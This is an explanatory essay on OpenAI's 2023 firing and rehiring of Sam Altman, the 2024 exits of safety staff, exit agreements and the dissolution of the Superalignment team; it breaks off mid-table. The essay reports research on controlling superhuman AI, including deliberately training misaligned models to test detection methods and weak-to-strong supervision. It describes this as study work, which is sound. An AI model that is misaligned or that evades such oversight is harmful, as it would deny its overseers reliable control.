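# What OpenAI's 2024 safety departures show about the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

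## What happened in November 2023, and what reasons were given then?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had the job back within five days. In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which it had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Other safety and governance staff also left that year. Many commentators then looked back on the firing as a conflict over safety. How much the departures can add to that interpretation depends partly on what the public knew before anyone left.

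### Why a nonprofit board could fire the head of a company

OpenAI says its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A superintelligence would outmatch people altogether. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) describes alignment as steering AI systems towards the goals that people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. When they announced the project, they warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or even wipe it out. "Safety" is the usual word both for that worry and for much more ordinary ones, such as whether a chatbot already on sale gives harmful answers, and this ambiguity causes problems later.

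According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold a technology this powerful. To cover its computing costs, OpenAI created a commercial company under the nonprofit in 2019. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it at once. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their own financial stake, and a big purple box at the top of the paperwork said so.

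Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, who answer to its shareholders, OpenAI's directors answered to a mission. The Charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Directors with that duty may dismiss a successful chief executive, and may accept heavy losses for investors, if they judge that the mission requires it. OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, shareholders now own ordinary stock with no special cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake.

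### The five days

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March, and Platformer argued that the board had since tilted away from business interests. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each charitable dollar and that funded early research on the long-term risks of AI.

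Firing Altman took a majority of the six-member board, and Sutskever provided the necessary fourth vote. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November, the day before the announcement.

The directors told almost nobody in advance that they would fire Altman. According to *OpenAI*, a compilation of facts made that weekend by the newsletter writer thezvi, they informed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday night and gave Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, one minute's warning. They fired Altman on Friday afternoon over a video call that did not include Brockman. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as an employee. He quit the same day.

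Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to resign and bring Altman back, and two deadlines passed. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices on a visitor's badge. Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, was by then trying to rehire him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*, citing The New York Times, reported that the directors stood by their decision in a memo to staff. A few hours later Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group there.

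That offer gave the staff an alternative to staying at OpenAI. On Monday 20 November they sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated both Altman and Brockman. The number of signatures rose through the day from 505. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Two details in the letter bear on the board's reasons. The staff complained that the directors had never given any written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts. They also reported that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which they offered as proof that the board was unfit. The statement looks less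 extreme when read alongside the Charter, since a board with a duty to humanity and none to shareholders could coherently believe it, but it was a remarkable thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake.

Sutskever also signed, which meant demanding his own removal from the board. He had posted that morning, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

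The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman also returned, and Murati went back to her old post. Of the directors who had voted for the firing, only D'Angelo stayed, as Fortune (2023) noted the next morning. In messages formalizing the change on 29 November, OpenAI listed the new board as D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Semafor's *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman's return* reported that Altman and Brockman had wanted their board seats back but did not get them, and that Altman had to accept an independent investigation of the events.

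### The reasons, and how they pulled apart

The only reason the board gave in its announcement of 17 November was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. They gave no example of what he had been less than candid about. The firing would be a safety matter if he had hidden a skipped safety check, for example, but not if he had hidden a side business. The directors also invoked the mission of benefiting all humanity, but OpenAI included that statement in most things it published.

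Sutskever gave staff what sounded more like a motive. At a company-wide meeting on Friday afternoon, employees asked him whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He disagreed and, in the version thezvi quotes, called it "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which meant making sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone. Gruber (2023) relays a matching account by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, whose source had been briefed on the remarks. The Information, which had a transcript, reported that employees had been arguing before the firing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Some of them took the exchange to mean that Sutskever thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast.

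The employees took that last step themselves. An OpenAI director would have to defend any major decision by appealing to the mission, because the Charter offers no other ground, so an outsider can learn less from the remark than it seems. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relayed a report that Sutskever also told staff that Altman's behaviour and his dealings with the board had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI. This repeats the complaint about candour and adds a reason why candour mattered. It makes the two explanations look closer than they did in most of the coverage, though it still leaves out what Altman had done.

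The press soon reported possible reasons for the firing. On Saturday Mollman cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the shake-up, and that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to sell generative AI products and how to limit their potential harm. Hetzner and Ivanova, citing the same reporting, wrote that the dispute had come to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference earlier that month. The company had launched custom chatbots there, a step towards software agents that can carry out tasks by themselves, and Platformer noted reports that the launch infuriated Sutskever. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, recommended a long article from The Atlantic and said it strongly supported the theory that OpenAI was split between bringing products to market quickly and doing research cautiously.

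The interpretation of the firing as a conflict over safety appeared in print within a day or two, so it did not originate with the 2024 departures. The evidence for it was thin because it came largely from unnamed people and was mostly about Sutskever, who cast one of the four votes. It revealed much less about D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had access to the board but was not a director. He told employees on Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices", and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Two days later he was among the first to sign the letter against the board.

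Shear's denial carried more weight, because the board had just hired him and he had asked about its reasons before accepting. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," Shear (2023) posted at one o'clock on Monday morning, adding that the reasoning was "completely different". Some readers took the word "specific" to leave room for a general loss of confidence that partly involved safety. That may read too much into one word of a late-night post, but nobody could check, because Shear did not say what the board's reasoning was.

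The denials continued after Altman's return but were no more informative. In late November a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the board had not acted because of the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its progress. The same person denied that the directors had ever received a letter from researchers about a breakthrough called Q*, which some outlets had suggested was the hidden cause. A senior employee said staff had heard repeatedly that the heart of the dispute "was not over AI safety", but not what it was over.

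### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate why the old board had fired Altman. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. The lawyers ruled out worries about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, about whether its products were safe and secure, about its finances, and about what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

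WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and rationale. The lawyers therefore accepted that the directors had fired Altman because they believed he had lacked candour. They criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That last finding concerns whether the directors should have fired him, which is a separate question from why they did. Altman rejoined the board.

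This was the best evidence against the safety explanation available at the time. It rested on interviews and documents, whereas Shear had relied on a few hours of conversation. It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development as well as product safety, which counts against the explanation that Altman was fired for commercialising too fast. But OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI released only a summary of the report. Outsiders therefore could not see how the lawyers had reached their findings. The phrase "a breakdown in trust" also leaves the subject open, as "not consistently candid" had, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about anything, including safety. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust" and did not say over what.

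By April 2024, there were still several possible explanations for the firing. Altman had been trying to raise billions for a new chip company, and he might have concealed his outside ventures from the directors. Employees' complaints about how he treated them might have been decisive; a December 2023 article by Tiku, in the writer Gwern's collection, called such complaints a major factor. According to press reports, Altman had tried to push Toner off the board, so the firing might have been part of a fight for control. Or he might have misled the directors about safety, in which case the official reason and the safety explanation would be the same complaint. Each explanation fits the 17 November statement, and OpenAI had published no details that would let an outsider rule any of them out.

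## Who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, and what did they say?

The ten people in the table below worked on safety, policy or governance at OpenAI and left between February and late November 2024. News reports usually quoted Jan Leike and then listed others who had left, which made the group sound more unanimous than it was. Several of the ten criticised the company, others gave personal reasons or none, and John Schulman made a point of defending its leaders. None of them mentioned Altman's firing when they announced their departures, though Daniel Kokotajlo brought it up in an interview four months later.

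| Who | Left in 2024 | Work at OpenAI | Reason given | When the problem arose, in their account | Mentions the firing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | 15 February | Superalignment team | None ("no comment") | Not stated | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance research | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | Before November 2023, and worse afterwards | Not on leaving; yes in August |
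| Cullen O'Keefe | April | Policy and legal work | None; moved to an independent role | Not stated | No |
| Gretchen Krueger | 14 May | Policy research | Shared Leike's and Sutskever's concerns and had others, including accountability and transparency | Not stated | No |
| Jan Leike | Mid-May | Co-leader, Superalignment team | Disagreed with the leadership over core priorities | "Past years" and "past few months" | No |
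| John Schulman | August | Co-founder, alignment research | Wanted hands-on alignment work; denied any lack of support for it | Alleges no problem | No |
| Miles Brundage | October | Head of AGI Readiness | Freedom to publish, independence, work largely done | Not stated | No |
| Lilian Weng | 15 November | Vice president of research and safety | Ready for something new | Alleges no problem | No |
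| Richard Ngo | Mid-November | Governance research | Several, including less trust that the work would do good | "The last twelve months" | Not by name |
| Rosie Campbell | Late November | Policy research, AGI Readiness | Could pursue the mission better elsewhere after her team's dissolution | Roughly "the last year" | No |

### Leike's thread

Leike's first statement, on Tuesday 14 May, was only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He explained why that Friday in a thread on X, which thezvi copied out in full. Leike wrote that when he joined, he had expected OpenAI to be better than anywhere else for research on controlling superintelligence. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", and they had "finally reached a breaking point".

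Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. The subjects he said it neglected included alignment, security, monitoring, confidentiality and effects on society, so his complaint covered both long-term risks and everyday safety.

In May 2024 Leike described his team as "sailing against the wind" over the "past few months", and said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Those months came after Altman's return, as did most of the Superalignment team's ten-month existence. If Leike had written nothing else, the natural explanation would be that things got worse for safety researchers after the board lost.

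However, Leike also wrote that over "the past years", "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". He had been at OpenAI for about three years, so his complaint must cover some of the time before November 2023, and probably the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. If he was right, the directors could have been worried about a real neglect of safety when they voted to fire Altman, but Leike did not say whether they were. He mentioned only "leadership", not the board or Altman. He was also writing in May 2024, just after losing an argument over resources, which may have made him remember those earlier years as worse than they had seemed at the time.

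On the day of the thread, Goldman and Kahn (2024) connected both exits to the firing in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. They wrote that the exits followed months of speculation about the firing, and that safety had clearly been a point of contention among board members.

Altman replied the same day. He praised Leike's contributions, said he was very sad to see him leave, and wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do", according to Quartz. He promised a longer post, and on Saturday Brockman published one signed "Sam and Greg". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that the two men said they were willing to delay releases for safety. They also cited the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for managing severe risks from its models.

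thezvi complained that nothing in the longer post was new. It also left Leike's two main claims alone: neither man denied that products had come first or that the Superalignment team had gone short of computing power. But Altman did not concede those claims either. An executive can agree that there is "a lot more to do" while believing that the company has taken safety seriously all along.

### The other critics

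Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, said he quit because he was losing confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This was a prediction about the company's future behavior and included no specific accusation about 2023. In August, he gave a fuller account to Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said his concerns about OpenAI's changing culture began before the firing, and that he "had already started to consider" leaving by then. Then Altman came back and the board lost three members whom Goldman describes as focused on AGI safety. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo said. He felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" ever since.

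Kokotajlo's account is the most useful of the ten for connecting the departures with the firing, because he described the order of events. By his account, his worry about safety came before the firing, which counts against the idea that the conflict was only a product of the firing's failure. But that failure settled his decision to leave. He also told Goldman that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes, so his account is evidence about the mood among some of the staff, not about why four directors voted as they did. He gave it nine months after the events, when he was already a public critic of the company.

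Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and announced it on X eight days later. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes her as writing, "I made my decision independently." She added that she shared their concerns and had more of her own. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and enforcement of its own policies, and to do more about its effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She warned readers not to treat these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected".

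Krueger listed accountability and transparency among the things OpenAI should do better. Both are fairly close to what the old board had complained about, so a reader who already believes that Altman was less than candid with the directors will see a match. But many employees at other companies also want more transparency from management without having a view on whether the chief executive misled the board.

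Ngo, a governance researcher who had been at OpenAI since 2021, came closest to mentioning the firing in a farewell. In mid-November 2024, he told colleagues that he still had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. These questions had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world. The firing had happened almost exactly a year earlier, so he very likely had it in mind. But that year also included the end of the Superalignment team, the row over exit agreements described below, and the departure of many of his colleagues.

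Even if Ngo did mean the firing, he was saying that he did not understand it. He worked on governance inside the company and still had unanswered questions a year later, so outsiders cannot learn the answers from his message. He also played down his complaint. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote, in a passage that Data Center Dynamics quoted, and he said he had really enjoyed his time at OpenAI.

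Campbell left a couple of weeks after Ngo. She wrote that she had been unsettled by some of the shifts of roughly the last year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She asked those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Futurism said it was unclear which changes she meant, but pointed out that the period matched the firing. Since she was writing in November, "roughly the last year" could also simply mean that year, with no reference to the firing. She added that she was glad OpenAI had supported the "slightly weird" policy research she did there.

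Brundage ran the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI split the team up when he left in October. Campbell gave his departure and the team's dissolution as her reasons for thinking she could do more good elsewhere. Brundage had also been Ngo's boss. Three of the ten exits therefore came from one small part of the company within about six weeks, and they shouldn't be counted as three separate judgments of OpenAI. Krueger said her decision to leave was independent, and it seems more so than these three.

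### The leavers who did not blame OpenAI

Schulman's statement is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the departures were a protest. He had co-founded OpenAI and worked on alignment there, and in August he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. In a note to colleagues, reproduced in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he explained that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," and wrote that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

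This contradicts Leike quite directly, and the two men were writing less than three months apart. Both could still be right. "Alignment" covers both research on superintelligence, which was Leike's subject, and the training that makes an existing chatbot follow instructions, which helps to sell it. A company could fund the training well and the research poorly. OpenAI's leaders may also have given alignment more resources after Leike embarrassed them. Neither explanation has much support beyond the fact that it would reconcile the two accounts.

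Schulman may have mentioned support for alignment research in his note only to be polite. He was a co-founder leaving for a competitor, with friends staying behind and good reason to part on good terms. But he could have thanked everybody without mentioning it, as most people in his position would have done. His later career also fits the reasons he gave. By February 2025 he had left Anthropic too, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining Mira Murati's new company. He looks more like someone choosing projects that interested him than someone escaping an unsafe laboratory. His note does not show that Leike was wrong about the Superalignment team, but it does mean that Schulman cannot be counted among people who left because OpenAI had abandoned safety.

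Weng had led the Safety Systems team, which built safeguards for OpenAI's models. After seven years at the company, she felt ready "to reset and explore something new" and had "extremely high confidence" that her team would continue to thrive, according to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. Farewell messages tend to be positive, so her praise is weaker evidence than Schulman's specific denial, though she made no complaint.

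Brundage wrote the longest explanation, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. The press quoted one line from it, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. (A frontier lab is a company that builds the most advanced models.) In the next sentence, he said that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unready today is different from being off track to be ready in time. He also called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction" and encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

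Brundage's reasons for leaving were mostly about independence. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he wrote about AI policy. He also wanted to publish more freely. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on what staff could publish and thought some rules were reasonable, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also thought he had already told the executives and the board much of what they needed to hear.

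That last reason overlaps with what Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, had told Goldman. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Brundage attributed the problem to the company's high profile, which meant that many people reviewed everything from many angles. The two felt very differently about OpenAI, but both found it hard to publish there, and neither said when it became hard.

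O'Keefe and Saunders gave no reasons for leaving. O'Keefe wrote that he was still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role", according to Gizmodo (2024). Saunders announced his resignation in a forum post describing some of his work, and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit. Business Insider wrote in May that he had left for reasons similar to Kokotajlo's, but this was a guess, and the article did not quote him. The guess may well have been right, since in August he and Kokotajlo jointly wrote that OpenAI's objections to a California AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith".

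### Did half the safety staff leave?

The most often cited figure for the size of the exodus, "nearly half", is based on numbers from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, so roughly 14 (47%) had left. He described the departures as uncoordinated, just "people sort of individually giving up".

These numbers came from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left in April but still had friends doing safety work at OpenAI. Goldman did not publish a list of the 30. A company spokesperson, replying a day late, said that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but gave no figures.

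The estimate of 14 departures looks about right. In May thezvi named seven safety researchers who had left in the previous six months: Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Ryan Lowe, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Goldman named eight more in August, including Schulman, which brings the total to 15. The figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Leike had said in an interview that the Superalignment team alone had about 20 people, which makes 30 for the whole company believable but still debatable.

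The 15 people who left did not all do so because they had given up on OpenAI. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information, though some commentators thought this was a pretext. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone who left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it. Schulman, who is also among the 15, wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, which is evidence against Kokotajlo's suspicion in his case. Some of the people who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

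A 47% loss within months would be high almost anywhere, but without the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, nobody can say how much of it was specific to safety. Transformer pointed out that the company also lost many senior people in 2024 who did not work mainly on safety, including Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew. An earlier generation of safety researchers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI years before Altman's firing, and Gizmodo has since traced a run of departing safety leaders that continued into 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also disbanded the team that had taken over some of Brundage's projects.

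### Why silence is hard to interpret

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. The company paid staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that for many employees was worth more than their salaries. They could sell the units only at events that OpenAI organised. The paperwork they signed on joining said that anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release", or OpenAI would cancel all their units, including those they had already earned.

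A general release is normally just a promise not to sue. The journalist Kelsey Piper explained, in posts that thezvi collected, that hardly anyone gave the line about a general release much thought. When employees left, they discovered that OpenAI's version was a long contract with a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Piper wrote in Vox, in a passage Willison reproduced, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The people who had signed therefore could not explain why they were saying so little.

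Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, though he thought this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing also left him free to say that the agreement existed. Piper published her report on 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. Altman responded a day later that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clause should not have been in any document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then obtained company documents that provided for cancelling vested equity and had Altman's signature on them. Executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely, but his signature made his explanation harder to accept.

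Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless the clause bound both sides. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. One former employee explained there that so few people might have reported their release because OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they had to write to the company for permission to say that they were free.

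The agreements banned criticism but allowed praise, so praise from someone who left before late May 2024 is weak evidence of what they thought, and we can't infer from Saunders's "no comment" whether he had criticisms. O'Keefe has said that he was under no such obligation, so the fact that he didn't complain is weak evidence that he had no major complaint, or at least none he wanted to make public. Schulman, Brundage, Weng, Ngo and Campbell all left after OpenAI had announced the change. They may still have worried about access to the events where they could sell their equity, but the old clause is not a good explanation for Schulman's defence of the leadership.

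The financial threat may never have been the main thing keeping people quiet. Another former employee, who had moved to the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in the same discussion that it had never affected their decisions and that they had assumed reasonable criticism was allowed. They attributed the silence to ordinary confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over former staff and their friends, and researchers' wish to look neutral. The confidentiality agreements matter most for the history of the firing, because OpenAI's promises in May 2024 left them in place and they cover information such as what Altman told the board about safety and what the staff knew of it.

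Ryan Lowe's case shows how little a quiet exit reveals. In the spring of 2024 he said publicly only that he was grateful to have worked with Leike and that he had "a few projects in the oven". A year later, Fortune reported, he signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, alongside Kokotajlo and Krueger. He may have been unhappy all along, or he may have changed his mind because of the restructuring, which came after he left.

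## Why did the Superalignment team break up?

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, but dissolved it after ten months. Former insiders mostly blamed a shortage of computing power, saying OpenAI never delivered the amount it had publicly promised. There is fairly good evidence that the team went short, but much weaker evidence about when the shortage began. The timing matters because the shortage could have contributed to Altman's firing only if it began beforehand.

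### What OpenAI promised

Companies align chatbots largely by asking people which answers they prefer and training the model to give more answers like those. Leike expected this method to fail once AI systems did work too complicated for people to judge. He and Sutskever therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, test whether they could trust it, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align something smarter. One test was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the team's methods detected them.

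All this needed a great deal of "compute", or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment". He doubted that the team would ever have more than a hundred people, because he expected AI systems to do most of the work.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise twice. OpenAI first commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it adds "over the next four years" after "to date" and gives the purpose as working out how to align superintelligence.

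"Secured to date" is the clearest part of the promise. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that it covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. OpenAI had therefore promised a fixed amount of computing power, not a permanent fifth of its total. If the total grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of it. This was easy to miss. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources", though a listener had noticed the difference and sent in a question about it.

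The schedule was much vaguer. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little for ten months and still have been on schedule.

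OpenAI also didn't promise the compute to the Superalignment team specifically. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at running things at scale might then use most of the compute.

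So it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its word by May 2024, but that is a rather legalistic defence. Leike told Filan that OpenAI had picked a number large enough to show it was serious, and he thought the commitment might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. He was also confident that the team could get more compute if it found a good use for it. Researchers who joined because of that announcement had reason to expect a large share of the chips well before the fourth year.

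### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller allocation in the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

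According to OODA Loop, a member of the team also said that month that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, and that this was one of the issues that led several people to resign. The team was small and this person may also have spoken to Kahn, so they shouldn't be counted as a seventh source.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity, which was reasonable given the exit agreements OpenAI was still using. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources had worked on the team, or how much each had seen. Researchers at AI companies nearly always want more chips than they get, and Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from anyone else. Still, this complaint is more serious than the usual ones because OpenAI had made a public promise to the team.

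A figure came out two years later. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. They reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Older chips do less work, so the team's share of OpenAI's useful capacity would have been smaller still. Tech Brew does not specify whether the percentage refers to the compute secured by July 2023 or to the company's later and presumably larger total. Either way, it is far below 20%, and it is also well below the 5% a year that an even spread over four years would have given. (The "1% or 2%" from Kahn's source was only an example of how someone might interpret the promise, so the two figures do not confirm each other.)

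Despite the shortage of compute, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. This was a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How the team ended

The team had been without Sutskever, one of its two leaders, for about six months when OpenAI dissolved it. He formally remained an employee but never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to some reports, he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after late November.

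Sutskever announced his exit on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) cites a person familiar with the situation who called Sutskever's exit the last straw for Leike after earlier disagreements with the company. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* notes that OpenAI had just announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. According to Kahn, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company.

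OpenAI described this as a reorganisation. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals, and that Schulman would be the scientific lead for alignment. According to Axios, it also said the change had begun "weeks ago", which would be before either leader resigned. If so, the resignations did not cause the dissolution, and Leike may have quit partly because OpenAI was already breaking up his team. Kahn's account, in which the staff heard the news after Leike had left, does not rule this out, since managers often plan a reorganisation before they announce it. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the end of the team as planned.

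There is a respectable case for what OpenAI said it was doing, and Holmes discussed it two weeks later in The Information, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered their safety and responsibility teams, and all three companies argued that safety work belongs throughout a company rather than in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. The Superalignment team's history is a problem for the critics' argument too, because it was a dedicated team that was publicly promised resources and still did not get them.

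Altman and Brockman may also have lost interest in the team's kind of research. Kahn interpreted their reply to Leike as a plan to put much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Executives who held this view would disagree with the team about method and see little reason to set aside a fifth of the company's chips for a problem that did not exist yet. However, Altman and Brockman wrote the reply after the team broke up, so they may have been rationalising a decision they had made for other reasons.

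Schulman, the first leader of the new arrangement, left in August, less than three months after OpenAI had put him in charge. OpenAI has dissolved other safety teams since then, including Brundage's. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor, after 16 months, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist". Since OpenAI has broken up such teams repeatedly, and long after the crisis of 2023, the firing isn't needed to explain the end of the Superalignment team.

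### Did the shortage begin before the vote?

The directors voted to fire Altman on 16 November 2023. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute could have been one of their reasons only if it had begun by then. The table sorts the accounts by the period each one covers.

| Account | When given | Period it covers | What it says about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, interviewed by Filan and Wiblin | Summer 2023 | The team's first weeks | He expected to get more if the team needed it |
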